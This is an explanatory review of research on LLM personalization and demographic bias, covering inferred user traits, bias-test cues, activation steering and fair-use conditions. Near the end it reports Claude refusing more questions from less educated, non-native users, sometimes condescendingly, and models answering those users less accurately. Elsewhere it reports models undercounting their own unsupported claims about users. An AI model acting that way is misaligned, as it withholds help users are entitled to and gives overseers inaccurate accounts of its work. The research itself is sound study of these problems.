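When a request gave no sign of the user's race, the chatbots' recommendations were close to those they gave White users. Kantharuban and colleagues conclude that the chatbots treat White users as the default, so others have to reveal more about themselves to get suggestions that fit. The similarity alone is weak evidence that the chatbots assume users are White, because if most users are White, a single list meant to suit the average user will also resemble the list for White users.

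Better evidence comes from asking models to guess a user's race. In *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*, Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026) had three models label the writer of each request as Black, White or unknown. When a request gave no sign of race, Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo 2 7B answered "White" nearly every time, but GPT-5.2, a much more capable model, usually answered "unknown".

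Stating a race did not guarantee good personalization either. The neighbourhoods that Llama 3.1 70B suggested to users who said they were Black contained only 7.8 percent of the three cities' Black residents, compared with more than half for Gemini 1.5 Pro. A list of suggestions should be narrower than the full range of places where people live, but a model that sends nearly every Black user to the same few areas is still relying on a default, though a different one.

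The chatbots' explanations also varied by race. They emphasised lenient admissions more for Hispanic users and part-time work more for Black users, even when only the dialect changed and every user had similar grades and the same concern about cost. When users stated their race, the chatbots mentioned science and technology more to Asian users and agricultural programmes more to Black users. The mentions of agricultural programmes may partly reflect the history of the recommended colleges, several of which began as agricultural schools. The emphasis on lenient admissions has no similar explanation, because the request already included the student's grades.

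### Guesses that persist against what the user says

Once a user says "I'm a man," hobbies that are more common among women should not change the assistant's estimate of his gender, but in small models they sometimes do.

*Reading Between the Prompts* (Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández, 2025) tested three open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on 14,000 scripted conversations. In each, the user gave an introduction, with or without stating a demographic group, and then asked for advice about foods, drinks, hobbies or character traits over six more rounds. The items were either neutral, such as bread, or stereotypically linked to a group, such as miso soup for Asian users and beer for men. In some conversations, the stereotypes matched a different group from the one the user had stated.

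The researchers then looked for signs that the models had guessed the user's group. When asked directly, for example "What is my race?", the models named the stereotyped group in at most 2 percent of cases where the user had not stated one. Indirect questions revealed more. After a conversation full of stereotypically Asian items, Llama 3.1 8B included Korean street food and K-pop when asked for a story about a festival "from my culture".

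The researchers also used a small classifier, trained to recognize introductions from each group, to read the models' internal activations, which are the numbers a model computes as it processes text. The classifier labelled Gemma 2 9B's user as Asian 98.8 percent of the time after the conversations with stereotypically Asian items, and 7.4 percent of the time after neutral ones. For Llama, the figures were 24.6 percent and zero.

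Stating an identity reduced these guesses but did not always prevent them. In Gemma, when users said they were white but mentioned items associated with another group, the classifier picked the stereotyped group more often than the stated one. The same happened with non-binary users. In Llama, the classifier assigned users the wrong gender up to 38.6 percent of the time. Clashing stereotypes also affected Gemma's written answers to indirect questions, raising the share that named the wrong gender by 8 to 26 percentage points, depending on the genders involved.

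These conversations are an extreme case because every round contained a stereotype, while a real man who designs clothes would also talk about his commute and his landlord. The classifier is also imperfect. On neutral conversations, it tended to label Llama's and Gemma's users as children, which is probably not what the models had inferred. The changes in written answers are stronger evidence, but only Gemma showed them consistently.

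An assistant with memory can carry a guess about a user into later conversations. In *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?*, Karadal and Keküllüoğlu (2025) gave ChatGPT a user's Republican or Democratic views on guns, abortion, diversity programmes and vaccination, without naming a party. They stored these views through custom instructions or the memory feature, then asked eight questions on other subjects in new chats. Answers for the Republican-leaning user mentioned "economy" and "local" more often, while answers for the Democratic-leaning user mentioned "democracy" and "global" more often. The study was small, and the answers of the model it used, GPT-4o, also vary by chance.

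ChatGPT's guess about the user's politics may well have been accurate, since views on guns predict views on other political issues. But an attribute that predicts a user's beliefs can still be a bad reason to change the answer. Someone who asks whether a government should put the economy or the climate first may want to hear the arguments rather than their own probable opinion.

### Why the choice of cue changes the findings

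To test whether a model treats groups differently, researchers have to signal the user's group somehow, and their results depend partly on the signal they choose. *One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results* (Weeber, Neplenbroek and colleagues, 2026) compared six cues on seven models. Four of the cues were a name or an explicit statement, placed in either the user's message or the system prompt (the developer's general instructions). The other two were chat histories, one written by a person and the other by a language model. The study used 1,666 questions about matters such as medical symptoms, salaries and personal quarrels, selected so that the answers should not depend on the user's age, gender or race.

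They tested each cue on 24 combinations of a task and an attribute. An explicit statement in the user's message, such as "I am a woman," produced significant differences between groups in 20 of them. Chat histories written by real people did so in nine, and names in the system prompt in only one. The same model might therefore seem fair when tested with names and biased when tested with explicit statements.

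Weeber and colleagues suggest that a model may treat an explicit statement about the user as a request for personalization, even when the question that follows is unrelated. That interpretation would make sense in many human conversations, but it causes problems when software adds the statement automatically, because the user never chose to mention it.

When the prompt stated a user's age, the models recommended salaries up to $5,000 higher for older users and told them to seek medical attention over 10 percentage points more often. Doctors had checked that the right answers to the medical questions did not depend on demographics. The salary questions already described the job and the person's experience, so age should have added little or nothing.

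Tonneau and colleagues reached a similar conclusion with 14.8 million requests for health, salary and legal advice. They signaled race and gender through names, explicit labels and past conversations, and also rewrote requests in African American English. For each cue, they measured how answers to the various questions shifted from those given without a cue. The shifts depended more on the kind of cue than on the group it indicated. Their correlation was about .98 between Black and White users under the same cue, but about .66 for the same group under different cues.

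In eight of nine combinations of model and task, at least one cue made the answers more favourable to Black users and another made them less favourable. The same was true of men and women. A study using a single cue would have found a different direction from most cues in 32 percent of cases for race and 23 percent for gender. Many of the differences were small, however. The largest from dialect, in OLMo 2, were between 4 and 8 percent.

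The cues also differed in how clearly they signalled race. GPT-5.2 recognized Black users 99 percent of the time from an explicit label, 9 to 36 percent of the time from names, depending on the list of names, and less than 2 percent of the time from past conversations. A past conversation may therefore give a model little basis for guessing most users' race.

A cue can also change an answer even if the model guesses nothing about the user. OLMo 2 never identified a writer of African American English as Black, yet dialect affected its answers more than those of the other models. The rewritten requests used different grammar and simpler sentences, and a model may respond to those directly. Someone who writes casually might get a casual reply, whatever the model assumes about them. The result may be just as unfair to the user, but stopping the model from guessing race would not fix it.

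Kantharuban and colleagues varied a few grammatical features of dialect, while Tonneau and colleagues rewrote the whole request. This difference may also explain why Kantharuban and colleagues found almost no effect.

### Inventions that are not stereotypes

An assistant that states something about a user that the user never mentioned may be relying on a belief about a group or making it up. Sun, Zhang and Sheng (2026) separated the two in *The Personalization Mirage*. They gave 12 models three facts about each of 150 fictional users and set six tasks, such as choosing a birthday gift, writing a dating profile and describing the user's apartment. Another model, Claude Opus 4.7, sorted the resulting 143,616 claims about the users into four kinds.

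| Kind of claim | Meaning | Average share |
|---|---|---|
| Grounded | Restates what the user said | 25.9% |
| Reasonable | Goes one common-sense step further | 32.5% |
| Stereotype | Relies on the user's occupation or demographic group | 10.5% |
| Fabricated | Has no basis in the facts given | 31.1% |

The last two kinds make up over-inference, which accounted for 41.6 percent of claims on average, ranging from 35 percent for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 49 percent for Qwen3-8B. Only a quarter of the unsupported claims were stereotypes. For example, a model that knows someone is a software engineer and describes their apartment as modern and functional is using a belief about software engineers, but if it mentions warm lighting and a few plants, it is just adding details to the scene.

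A human who labelled 400 of the claims without seeing the judge's answers agreed with the judge on 90 percent of them. Still, it is not always clear whether a claim is a stereotype or an invention. For example, the claim that a software engineer is "probably single" could be either.

The overall rate of unsupported claims, 41.6 percent, also depends on the tasks. Three facts about a stranger are not enough to describe their apartment, and 58 percent of the claims in that task were unsupported, including 20 percent that were stereotypes. In recommendation letters, 48 percent of claims were unsupported but few were stereotypes, because the models invented achievements typical of such letters. The rate was 27 percent for birthday gifts, where a model could suggest climbing chalk for someone who climbs. Sun and colleagues counted an invented detail as unsupported even if the task required one,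 so 41.6 percent is not an estimate for everyday questions.

The models were more careful when Sun and colleagues asked them to list what they could infer about the user and give the evidence. The judge rejected only 0.7 to 4.6 percent of those inferences. Over-inference in the other tasks therefore came partly from having to produce a finished dating profile or letter, not just from an inability to tell evidence from guesswork.

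Some models' checks of their own claims differed from the judge's. Qwen3-8B classified 13 percent of its claims as unsupported, while the judge classified 49 percent that way. Kimi K2.5 classified 58 percent of its claims as unsupported, compared with the judge's 43 percent. A low self-reported rate may therefore mean only that a model undercounts its unsupported claims. For most models, though, the self-checks were moderately good at identifying which of the model's answers had more unsupported claims.

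An unsupported claim about a user does more damage if the assistant saves it, because the assistant may treat it in a later conversation as something the user said. In a small trial with two fictional users and eight rounds of conversation, GPT-5.5's memory grew from about 19 inferred attributes to 125. It kept "urban professional lifestyle" even after one user described visiting a big city for the first time for fun. The models had instructions to retain earlier attributes, so the test itself caused part of the growth.

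### Profile facts in unrelated questions

An attribute may not belong in an answer even if the user stated it and the assistant recorded it correctly. *Evaluating the Hidden Costs of Personalization in Large Language Models* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested this with PRISK, a set of 3,000 cases for measuring side effects of personalization. Each user had a memory of past conversations and a profile of ten attributes, including age, gender, profession, health and preferences. Some questions were factual or mathematical problems whose answers could not depend on who was asking.

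A language model scored each answer for irrelevant references to the user, from 100 for none to 0 for many. All 13 models scored about 100 without user information. They averaged 95 with past conversations available and 51 with the profile. With the profile, Claude Haiku 4.5 fell to 12 and Gemini 2.5 Pro to 11, while GPT-5.4 stayed at 86 and GPT-5.4 mini at 97. So a model can be given a profile and still make few irrelevant references to the user.

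The software added the profile to every user message but searched past conversations only when it determined that the question required it. This is probably why the profile did more damage than the memory. In the comparison of cues, an explicit statement in the user's message also had the largest effect. A developer might therefore reduce irrelevant personalization by retrieving an attribute only when a request needs it, instead of adding the whole profile to every question.

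Most of these intrusions made answers longer or odd rather than wrong. Models mentioned a user's job or mood while explaining a fact, or turned a factual answer into personal advice. On the standard tests of knowledge and reasoning, the profile lowered accuracy by at most 4.3 percentage points.

Wang and colleagues removed much of the problem by having five models consider whether the profile and past conversations were necessary for the question before answering it. When the models had both, Haiku's score rose from 16 to 91 and Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 22 to 81.

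The same precaution did little to prevent a less visible effect, in which an assistant leaves out a useful suggestion because of an attribute, such as the user being 68, without mentioning it. In another test, researchers measured how many of the options useful to each user appeared in models' advice to users with different profiles. GPT-5.4 mini included 87 percent of them without user information and 39 percent with the profile and past conversations. Considering relevance first raised the lower figure to only 45 percent. The missing options varied with attributes such as gender, age and health. A personalized answer may reasonably list fewer options, but the annotation had marked the missing ones as useful to that user.

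### Models that ignore the voice and models that use it

A voice can suggest the speaker's age and gender, cues that a typed request lacks. In *Personalization Without Stereotyping*, Ambilduke, Brun and colleagues (2026) tested whether eight speech models could use these cues on request and ignore them otherwise. They measured stereotyping by giving a model a spoken passage and having it choose between a stereotypical continuation and one that went against the stereotype. They measured personalization by explicitly asking for an answer suited to the speaker, such as choosing a men's or women's razor, or answering in a style suited to a child or an adult.

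For gender, the models that stereotyped less also tended to personalize less when asked. The pattern for age was similar but weaker. Some models may therefore look unbiased only because they make little use of the speaker's voice. Adding the speaker's age or gender as text improved personalization but also increased stereotyping, which supports this explanation. The share of stereotypical choices rose by 20 points for elderly speakers and by 5 points for women.

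A model that chooses stereotypical continuations only about half the time may still favor them once it is told a speaker's age. Voxtral chose the stereotypical continuation for elderly speakers 49 percent of the time, but it recognized only 13 percent of them as elderly. When a written label stated their age, it chose the stereotype 76 percent of the time. Qwen3-Omni recognized 88 percent of elderly speakers, yet it chose the stereotype 53 percent of the time without the label and 85 percent with it. It could detect the speakers' age but did not act on it until the age appeared in writing.

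Eight models are too few to show that reducing stereotyping must make personalization worse. The gender test was also narrow, since a model could pass it by matching the speaker's voice to the word "men's" or "women's" without knowing anything about what the speaker wanted.

Ambilduke and colleagues count demographic personalization as appropriate only when the user requests it. This makes the test easy to score, but it is too strict as a general rule. A child who asks how vaccines work should get an answer a child can follow, even without asking for one. The man with coeliac disease should not have to repeat his diagnosis each time he asks for a recipe. A request is strong evidence that an attribute matters, but the task itself can also provide good evidence.

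The researchers did not test adaptation to elderly speakers because deciding what suits them would require assuming things about their abilities or needs. The assistant helping a 68-year-old with her photos has the same problem. Even if she asked for an answer "suitable for my age", the assistant would have to guess what she meant, so it would do better to ask her.

### Finding a user attribute inside a model

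A model's own account of its reasons is unreliable, so researchers also look at its activations, the numbers each of its layers produces for each piece of text. They can search these numbers for a pattern that differs between, for example, conversations with women and conversations with men.

The usual tool is a linear probe, the kind of small classifier that Neplenbroek and colleagues used. It multiplies each activation by a weight and adds up the results, and training adjusts the weights until the total separates the groups. The weights define a direction, and moving the activations along it raises the probe's score for one group. In *What Kind of User Are You?*, Chen, Wu and colleagues found such directions for gender, age, education and socioeconomic status in several open models. Changing the activations along these directions altered the style and content of the models' answers.

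Changing the activations is important because it tests whether the model uses information about an attribute, while a probe only shows that the information is present. For example, a model's activations may encode a user's gender, inferred from the conversation, without this affecting an answer about tax.

Neplenbroek and colleagues added a multiple of the probe's weights to the activations to push them toward the identity the user had stated. For every group, the models then treated the stated group as the most likely one in more than 77 percent of conversations, despite the clashing stereotypes. For many groups, they did so in all conversations. Pushing too hard ruined the answers, which eventually contained only the group's name.

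The method failed when users had not stated an identity. Pushing the activations toward "no information" made the models mention the stereotyped group even more often in answers to indirect questions. Restoring a fact the user had given was easier than preventing a model from inferring one the user had not.

Yan, Wu and Le (2026), in *Locating and Controlling Implicit Personalization in Large Language Models*, instead removed the effect of a cue. Their method works as follows:

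1. Write pairs of conversations that match except that one contains indirect cues, such as a Kwanzaa celebration or playground games, and the other contains neutral details. End both with a request for five films.
2. Subtract the activations for the neutral conversation from those for the one with cues. The result is the difference the cues made inside the model.
3. Find the layers where this difference affects the output, by copying activations from one conversation into the other.
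4. Average the differences over many pairs to get a single direction for the attribute.
5. As the model writes its recommendations, measure how far its activations point in that direction, multiply this amount by a chosen strength, and subtract the result.

If the activations point 3 units in the direction for race, a strength of 1 subtracts 3 and leaves zero, which removes the signal. A strength of 5 subtracts 15 and leaves −12, which is a larger signal in the opposite direction.

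In the conversations with the clearest effects, the size of the internal difference correlated strongly with how much the recommendations changed (up to .87). Cues associated with Black users or children changed the recommendations of all five models, while cues associated with White users did not change any model's recommendations.

At a strength of 5, the method reduced the share of films associated with the cued race in Qwen3-8B's lists by 9 to 13 percentage points. Subtracting a random direction had almost no effect. The method often worked better than telling the model to ignore demographics, which sometimes moved Mistral 7B's recommendations the wrong way. Accuracy on a broad knowledge test fell by at most 2.8 points. But the reduction was smaller at lower strengths, so the best results for Qwen came from reversing the signal rather than removing it.

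Removing one attribute without disturbing another was harder. Tests of three models on conversations with cues for two attributes gave 18 settings. The targeted content fell significantly in seven of them, and the content linked to the other attribute stayed the same in only three. In Mistral, removing the gender direction cut gender-associated films by 17 points and did not affect race-associated films. In Qwen, removing one attribute could also weaken the other.

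It is also unclear what the direction represents. Someone who mentions Kwanzaa might get films about Black families either because the model inferred their race or because it stayed on topic. Yan and colleagues acknowledge that their design can't distinguish between these explanations. The difference matters to the user, who may want the model to continue a topic they raised. The models in these experiments had at most 14 billion parameters, so the results may not hold for the much larger models behind commercial assistants.

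### What developers tell their models to do

Published rules on guessing users' traits mostly concern sensitive attributes and children. Google aims to avoid making assumptions about sensitive data unless the user asks. Claude does not save such data by default, which limits what later conversations can draw on. Neither rule clearly covers the student who mentions a volunteer group, because the cue is in the request itself and the model may never state its guess.

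Age gets different treatment because a wrong guess can leave a child without protection. OpenAI predicts users' ages even though they did not ask for it. Under Anthropic's constitution, which sets out how Claude should behave, Claude should adapt when there are signs that a user is a minor, but avoid unfounded assumptions about age based on indirect evidence.

These rules would not stop an assistant from giving the 68-year-old twelve steps for moving her photos, because she stated her age herself and Claude's default does not cover it. The assistant would still have to judge whether her age is relevant to her question.

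## Which groups gain and which lose when a group attribute is used

An assistant that ignores age may still serve older users worse than others, because a single answer for everyone mostly fits the largest group. Using age could correct this. But using an attribute can improve answers on average while making them worse for some of the people who supplied it.

In an invented example, 90 percent of users are best served by an answer at 3 on a ten-point scale of simplicity, and the other 10 percent by an answer at 8. An assistant that can't tell the two groups apart minimizes its average squared error by choosing 3.5. The squared error is 0.25 for each user in the majority and 20.25 for each user in the minority, so an attribute that separated the groups would help the minority far more. A similar compromise may explain why the university lists resembled those for White users when a student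 gave no sign of race.

### Two conditions for fair use

Suriyakumar, Ghassemi and Ustun (2022), in *When Personalization Harms Performance*, define when the use of a group attribute is fair to the people who have it. They compare a personalized model, which receives people's group attributes, with a generic model trained on the same data without them. Let R(g, k) be the error rate for people in group g when the personalized model receives the label k, and R(g, none) their error rate under the generic model. Two conditions must hold for every group g:

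- Rationality: R(g, g) ≤ R(g, none). The group does no worse than it would without the attribute.
- Envy-freeness: R(g, g) ≤ R(g, k) for every other label k. The group would not get better predictions under another group's label.

Neither condition requires equal accuracy across groups. A model that is wrong about 5 percent of men and 30 percent of women can satisfy both, provided predictions for women would be no more accurate without the attribute or with the label "man". Suriyakumar and colleagues chose such conditions because a developer can equalize error rates by making predictions worse for the group with the lower error rate. Their test therefore detects harm caused by using the attribute, but not every inequality between groups.

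### How errors can fall overall and rise for one group

Suriyakumar and colleagues illustrate the problem with an example of 101 people whose true status depends entirely on their combination of age and sex. The table presents this example as a test for an illness.

| Group | People | Truth | Errors without attributes | Errors with attributes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Young women | 24 | Healthy | 0 | 24 |
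| Young men | 25 | Ill | 25 | 0 |
| Older women | 25 | Ill | 25 | 0 |
| Older men | 27 | Healthy | 0 | 0 |
| Everyone | 101 | | 50 | 24 |

The generic model can't distinguish between these people, so it predicts "healthy" for all of them, which is right for 51 and wrong for 50. The personalized model makes about half as many errors, but all of its errors are on young women, for whom the generic model made none.

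A common type of model, which adds separate effects for age and sex, cannot predict correctly for all four groups here. Suppose everyone starts with a score of b, being young adds y, being female adds f, and the model predicts illness when the total is above zero. Young men score b + y and older women score b + f. If the model correctly predicts illness for both groups, both scores are positive, and so is their sum, 2b + y + f. The scores for young women (b + y + f) and older men (b) have the same sum, so at least one of them must also be positive, and the model wrongly predicts illness for that group.

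The model has to get some group wrong, and training leaves the errors in the smallest group because that keeps total error lowest. For example, with b at −1 and both effects at 2, older men score −1, young men and older women score 1, and young women, the group the model gets wrong, score 3. Adding a term of −4 for people who are both young and female would lower young women's score to −1 and remove every error.

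The example breaks both conditions because young women would do better without the attributes, and would also do better if they claimed to be older men. Lying about only their age or only their sex would not help them. Older men gain nothing from stating their age and sex, but the conditions allow this.

A language model can represent combinations of attributes, so this proof doesn't apply to it directly. But it could make a similar mistake with a profile that lists "68" and "database administrator" on separate lines, by simplifying its answer for the age and adding jargon for the job instead of working out what an older database administrator needs.

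Harm to a group can also start earlier, when a developer chooses between models. In another invented example, a model makes 40 errors and can use only one of two diagnostic tests. The first test would prevent 15 of those errors, all in the larger group, and the second would prevent 10, all in the smaller group. A developer who picks the model with the fewest errors will choose the first test, so only the larger group benefits.

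### Sleep apnea and other clinical predictions

The same pattern appears in real medical data. Suriyakumar and colleagues trained a model to screen 1,152 patients for obstructive sleep apnea, a disorder in which breathing repeatedly stops during sleep. They then added age and sex as inputs.

| Group | Patients | Error without attributes | Error with attributes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women under 30 | 48 | 38.1% | 26.8% |
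| Men under 30 | 49 | 23.9% | 26.7% |
| Women 30 to 60 | 304 | 30.3% | 29.1% |
| Men 30 to 60 | 447 | 15.4% | 15.2% |
| Women over 60 | 123 | 19.3% | 21.9% |
| Men over 60 | 181 | 11.0% | 8.2% |
| Everyone | 1,152 | 20.4% | 19.4% |

Using the attributes prevented errors for about 15 patients across four groups and caused errors for about 5 in the other two. Women under 30 gained the most. A breakdown by sex alone would show fewer errors for women overall and hide the increase among women over 60.

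These are errors on the training data. On patients held back for testing, using the attributes raised the overall error by 1 point, to 34.2 percent. No group gained measurably, and one lost 9.6 points. Training a separate model for each group cut the overall test error by 7 points, but one group still lost 7.8 points. The results for single groups are uncertain because the test set, a fifth of the patients, would include only about ten women under 30.

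In four of six clinical datasets, the standard way of adding attributes significantly violated fair use for at least one group. No remedy worked in every dataset. In one dataset of heart patients, the standard model harmed older men. Giving each combination of age and sex its own term fixed this but harmed older women. Training a separate model for each group eliminated all the violations in another heart dataset, but raised the error for HIV-positive patients over 30 in an intensive care dataset.

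In a model predicting deaths among patients with acute kidney injury, adding race and sex reduced accuracy for Black men and for men whose race was recorded as "other". Men in the "other" group would have received better predictions by reporting any other race. Switching both groups back to the generic model removed the harm. Black women needed a separate model. The personalized model was wrong for them more than half the time, and a model trained only on their data cut that error by more than 30 points.

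### Honest disclosure and the choice to withhold

If both conditions hold, people who want accurate predictions do best by reporting their group truthfully. If either fails, some of them have a reason to withhold it or lie. A user who notices that mentioning her age brings longer and simpler answers may stop mentioning it, or falsely say she is a software engineer. Either response leaves the assistant with worse information about her.

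People may choose not to disclose personal information even to a fair system. Joren, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Participatory Personalization in Classification*, model this decision as the benefit of more accurate predictions minus the harm of disclosure, such as lost privacy. Someone might reasonably keep an HIV diagnosis private if reporting it would make predictions only slightly more accurate.

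Participatory systems let people choose what to report, and tell them how much each attribute should improve the predictions they receive. In the simplest version, people report all of the requested attributes or none. Another version asks for one attribute at a time, so a person can give their age and then decline to give their HIV status. The design drops questions whose answers would not improve accuracy. Reporting a group attribute must improve predictions on average for people in that group, and people who report nothing must get predictions at least as good as the generic model's.

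In the 101-person example above, which swaps the age labels used by Joren and colleagues, young women and older men would opt out and get the generic prediction, "healthy", which is right for both groups. Young men and older women would opt in and get the correct prediction, "ill". Errors would fall to zero, and nobody would disclose anything without a benefit. People would need to be told what they stand to gain, because a young woman who believed that more information always helps would opt in and get a wrong prediction.

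Guessing the attribute of someone who opted out would defeat the purpose of opting out. A system that correctly inferred that a person was a young woman would give her the wrong prediction she had avoided by withholding that information. An assistant does much the same if it lets users leave age out of their profile and then infers age from a mention of grandchildren. Claude's switches for sensitive topics let users choose what it saves, but users can't tell from a switch alone how much saving a topic would improve the answers they get.

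### Testing an assistant with users' own ratings

Most requests to an assistant have no single correct answer from which to calculate an error rate. For these, a developer could test fair use by asking users which answer they prefer:

1. Take real requests from each user. For each one, generate an answer with the user's attribute, one without it and one with another group's label, keeping everything else the same.
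2. Show the user the answers without saying which is which, and ask which they would rather have received.
3. Compare the results within combined groups, such as women over 65 with technical jobs, as well as for women and older people overall.

The assistant passes if every group likes the answers made with its own label at least as much as either alternative. For questions with a correct answer, such as whether two drugs are safe to take together, the developer should still check accuracy, because a user may prefer a wrong answer.

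*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) reports a similar comparison, but it used users' stored memories in general instead of a single group attribute. The 87 participants judged pairs of answers to their own past ChatGPT queries, where one answer was written with relevant memories and the other without. The memories included facts such as age and occupation, as well as preferences and recent events.

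| Instruction to the model | Preferred answer with memories | Preferred answer without | About the same |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use memories only if they clearly improve the answer | 43.3% | 40.6% | 16.1% |
| Use them where relevant | 38.7% | 41.9% | 19.4% |
| Use them whenever possible | 34.6% | 49.3% | 16.2% |

The results depended more on the model than on the instruction. When told to use memories where relevant, Claude Opus 5 did better with memories than without, by 48.1 to 36.5 percent, while Gemini 3.1 Pro did much worse with them, by 30.7 to 59.5 percent. The researchers selected the 15 of each person's 100 queries where memories changed the answer most, so the results don't describe ordinary use, where memories may often make little difference.

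A developer can't easily replace the users with an automatic judge. A language model given the same memories matched users' clear preferences only 59.6 percent of the time, and it favoured the personalized answers more often than they did. Users weren't perfectly consistent either. Ten participants who repeated 75 comparisons three days later chose the same side 68 percent of the time.

Inconsistent ratings and small groups make a full fair-use test hard to run. If a group prefers the personalized answers 55 percent of the time, distinguishing this from an even split takes about 400 independent comparisons. Two genders, six age bands and four ethnic groups make 48 combinations, which would need more than 19,000 comparisons. With 87 participants, the average combination would contain fewer than two people. A developer could test a few combinations that seem most at risk, but would miss any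 harm in the others.

### What a group result leaves open about one person

Using an attribute can be fair to a group and still make answers worse for many of its members. In an invented example, 60 of 100 older users are new to computers, and simpler answers raise their average rating from 5 to 8 out of 10. The other 40 are experienced, and their average rating falls from 8 to 5. The average for all older users rises from 6.2 to 6.8, so using age satisfies rationality even though 40 percent of them get worse answers. Splitting the group by experience would reveal this loss, but the new groups would also contain people who differ from their group's average.

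Predictions can also be about equally accurate across groups but worse for unusual people. *When Can Digital Personas Reliably Approximate Human Survey Findings?* (2026) tested how well language models could predict individuals' survey answers. Accuracy was similar across gender, age group and household stage, but it was lowest for people who gave uncommon answers. An older woman with rare tastes may therefore get poor predictions even if predictions for older women are, on average, as accurate as those for everyone else.

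Suriyakumar and colleagues state that fair use is not a guarantee for individuals. They recommend that a system that reports a group's average gain also show each person how much the attribute changed their own prediction and how well the test sample represented people like them. An assistant could similarly offer the 68-year-old both versions of the photo instructions and let her choose.

### Equal quality and identical content

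Comparing answers between groups requires deciding which differences matter. Two people who ask for the boiling point of ethanol should get the same fact, whatever their age or religion. If two people ask for a week of dinners and one has coeliac disease, the same wheat-based recipes would serve only one of them, so the content has to differ for the answers to be equally good.

Using a group attribute can also cause mistakes that ordinary measures of quality don't detect. *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots* (Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues, 2025) describes a request to ChatGPT for "5 simple projects for ece", which can mean early childhood education or electrical and computer engineering. When the stored name was Anthony, ChatGPT suggested engineering projects 95 percent of the time. When it was Ashley, ChatGPT suggested each kind about half the time. Both lists could be accurate and clearly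 written, but the early childhood projects are useless to an Ashley who studies engineering.

Differences in tone are harder to assess. In *Equal Access, Unequal Interaction* (2026), GPT-4 and a Llama model answered career questions from users with different stated identities. Neither model ever refused, and answer length hardly varied between groups, but some groups got warmer or more encouraging wording. The users' own ratings could show which group was better served, but a score for warmth can't, because extra encouragement might please one user and seem condescending to another.

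### Names and answer quality in ChatGPT

The ECE example comes from a study in which Eloundou and colleagues at OpenAI used real chats to test whether users' names affect ChatGPT's answers. Names are a common clue to gender and ethnicity, and at the time ChatGPT had access to the user's name in about 15 percent of a user's chats. The researchers took the first message of each chat, changed only the stored name, and generated new answers.

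GPT-4o rated GPT-4o mini's answers to 100,000 random messages on nine qualities, including accuracy, completeness and clarity. The ratings differed by less than 0.1 percent between male and female names, and by at most 0.15 percent between names associated with Asian, Black, Hispanic and White people. None of these differences was statistically significant. With this many chats, any average effect of names on quality was probably tiny, at least as GPT-4o judges quality.

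To measure harmful stereotypes, the researchers gave GPT-4o pairs of answers without telling it which name had produced which. They counted how often a pair matched a stereotype and subtracted how often it matched the reverse, so that random variation would cancel out. If both Anthony and Ashley got engineering projects half the time, a quarter of pairs would match the stereotype and a quarter would reverse it, for a score of zero. With the actual percentages, the ECE request would score about 45 percent. Such requests are rare, and the average gender score was a fraction of 1 percent in every domain. It was highest for open-ended tasks such as writing a story.

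The study also found slight differences in style. GPT-4o rated the language in answers to users with female names as simpler and less technical in about 53 percent of pairs, where 50 percent would mean no difference. However, human raters agreed only weakly with its ratings of simplicity. They agreed closely with its ratings of gender stereotypes, but much less with its ratings of stereotypes involving Hispanic names.

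Replaying the same message under different names isolates the effect of the name, but it leaves out other ways groups can get unequal service. People in different groups may write differently or ask about different subjects, and a model may handle some dialects or subjects less well. A model may also fail to recognize a user's race from a name, as GPT-5.2 often did in tests by Tonneau and colleagues, so a test with names can miss how the model would respond if it did recognize the user's race. OpenAI's *Evaluating fairness in ChatGPT* reports that the study focused on English, two genders, four racial and ethnic groups, and text.

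OpenAI still uses a version of the stereotype test. Its *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) reports a score of 0.0101 on more than 600 prompts that had produced high rates of bias in GPT-4o mini. The prompts are about ten times as difficult as ordinary requests, so OpenAI divides the raw result by ten to estimate the rate in normal use. GPT-5.2 Instant and GPT-5.3 Instant scored similarly. OpenAI also ran the test on GPT-5.6, still with GPT-4o as the judge. Both tests compare stereotypes between male and female names, so they don't measure whether answers are equally accurate for users of different races or levels of education.

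### Users who get less accurate answers

Stronger cues than a name have produced larger differences in answer quality. Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara (2024), in *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users*, put short user biographies before multiple-choice questions on science and common misconceptions. GPT-4, Llama 3 8B and an early version of Claude Opus all answered the misconception questions less accurately when the biography described a user with little education or limited English than when there was no biography. Accuracy fell most for users with both.

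Claude refused to answer almost 11 percent of questions from less educated, non-native speakers, compared with 3.6 percent when it was given no user biography. The researchers judged 44 percent of its refusals to less educated users to be condescending or mocking. In one refusal, Claude wrote that the terminology seemed outside the user's life experience in a small village, although it answered the same question correctly for other users. A person's education may be relevant to how an assistant explains an answer, but it does not justify withholding the answer.

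These models are now old. Poole-Dayan and colleagues also acknowledge that the biographies they had a language model write were partly caricatures, which may have exaggerated the effect. Country mattered less when users were highly educated. Among these users, GPT-4 and Llama 3 showed essentially no differences between Americans, Chinese and Iranians, while Claude still did worse for Iranians.

In a newer test with more explicit cues, most gaps were small. *Identity-Robust Language Model Generation via Content Integrity Preservation* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) added sentences such as "I am a senior citizen" to questions whose correct answers were the same for everyone. The test covered 18 identities and three open models. On questions about misconceptions, Llama 3.3 70B's accuracy varied by up to 3.8 points between identities and was lower than when the user stated no identity. Using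 the stated identity could only do harm on questions like these, so it fails the rationality condition.

The researchers summarize such gaps by averaging how far each identity's score lies from the mean. For example, if three groups scored 80, 82 and 84 percent, the average gap would be 1.3 points. The measured average was between 0.35 and 1.5 points in 11 of 12 combinations of model and test, and 4.5 points for gpt-oss-20B on a difficult general-knowledge test. The direction of small gaps may also depend on how the model learns about the user. On questions about personal quarrels, Weeber and colleagues found a slight difference between users aged 18 to 34 and those over 55 when users stated their age, but a slight difference in the opposite direction when models saw real people's chat histories.

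Llama's errors apparently did not come from missing knowledge. Zhang and colleagues trained probes on the model's activations to distinguish true from false answers, and the probes were right 86 to 87 percent of the time whichever identity the user stated. The identity therefore seems to affect only which answer the model gives.

Their remedy removes an identity only when it is irrelevant:

1. Find any statement of identity in the request, and have a language model judge whether removing it would change the information needed for the answer.
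2. Delete the irrelevant statements, keep the relevant ones, and generate an answer.
3. If wanted, adapt the style to the user's identity, then check that the meaning has stayed the same. If it has changed, use the answer from step 2.

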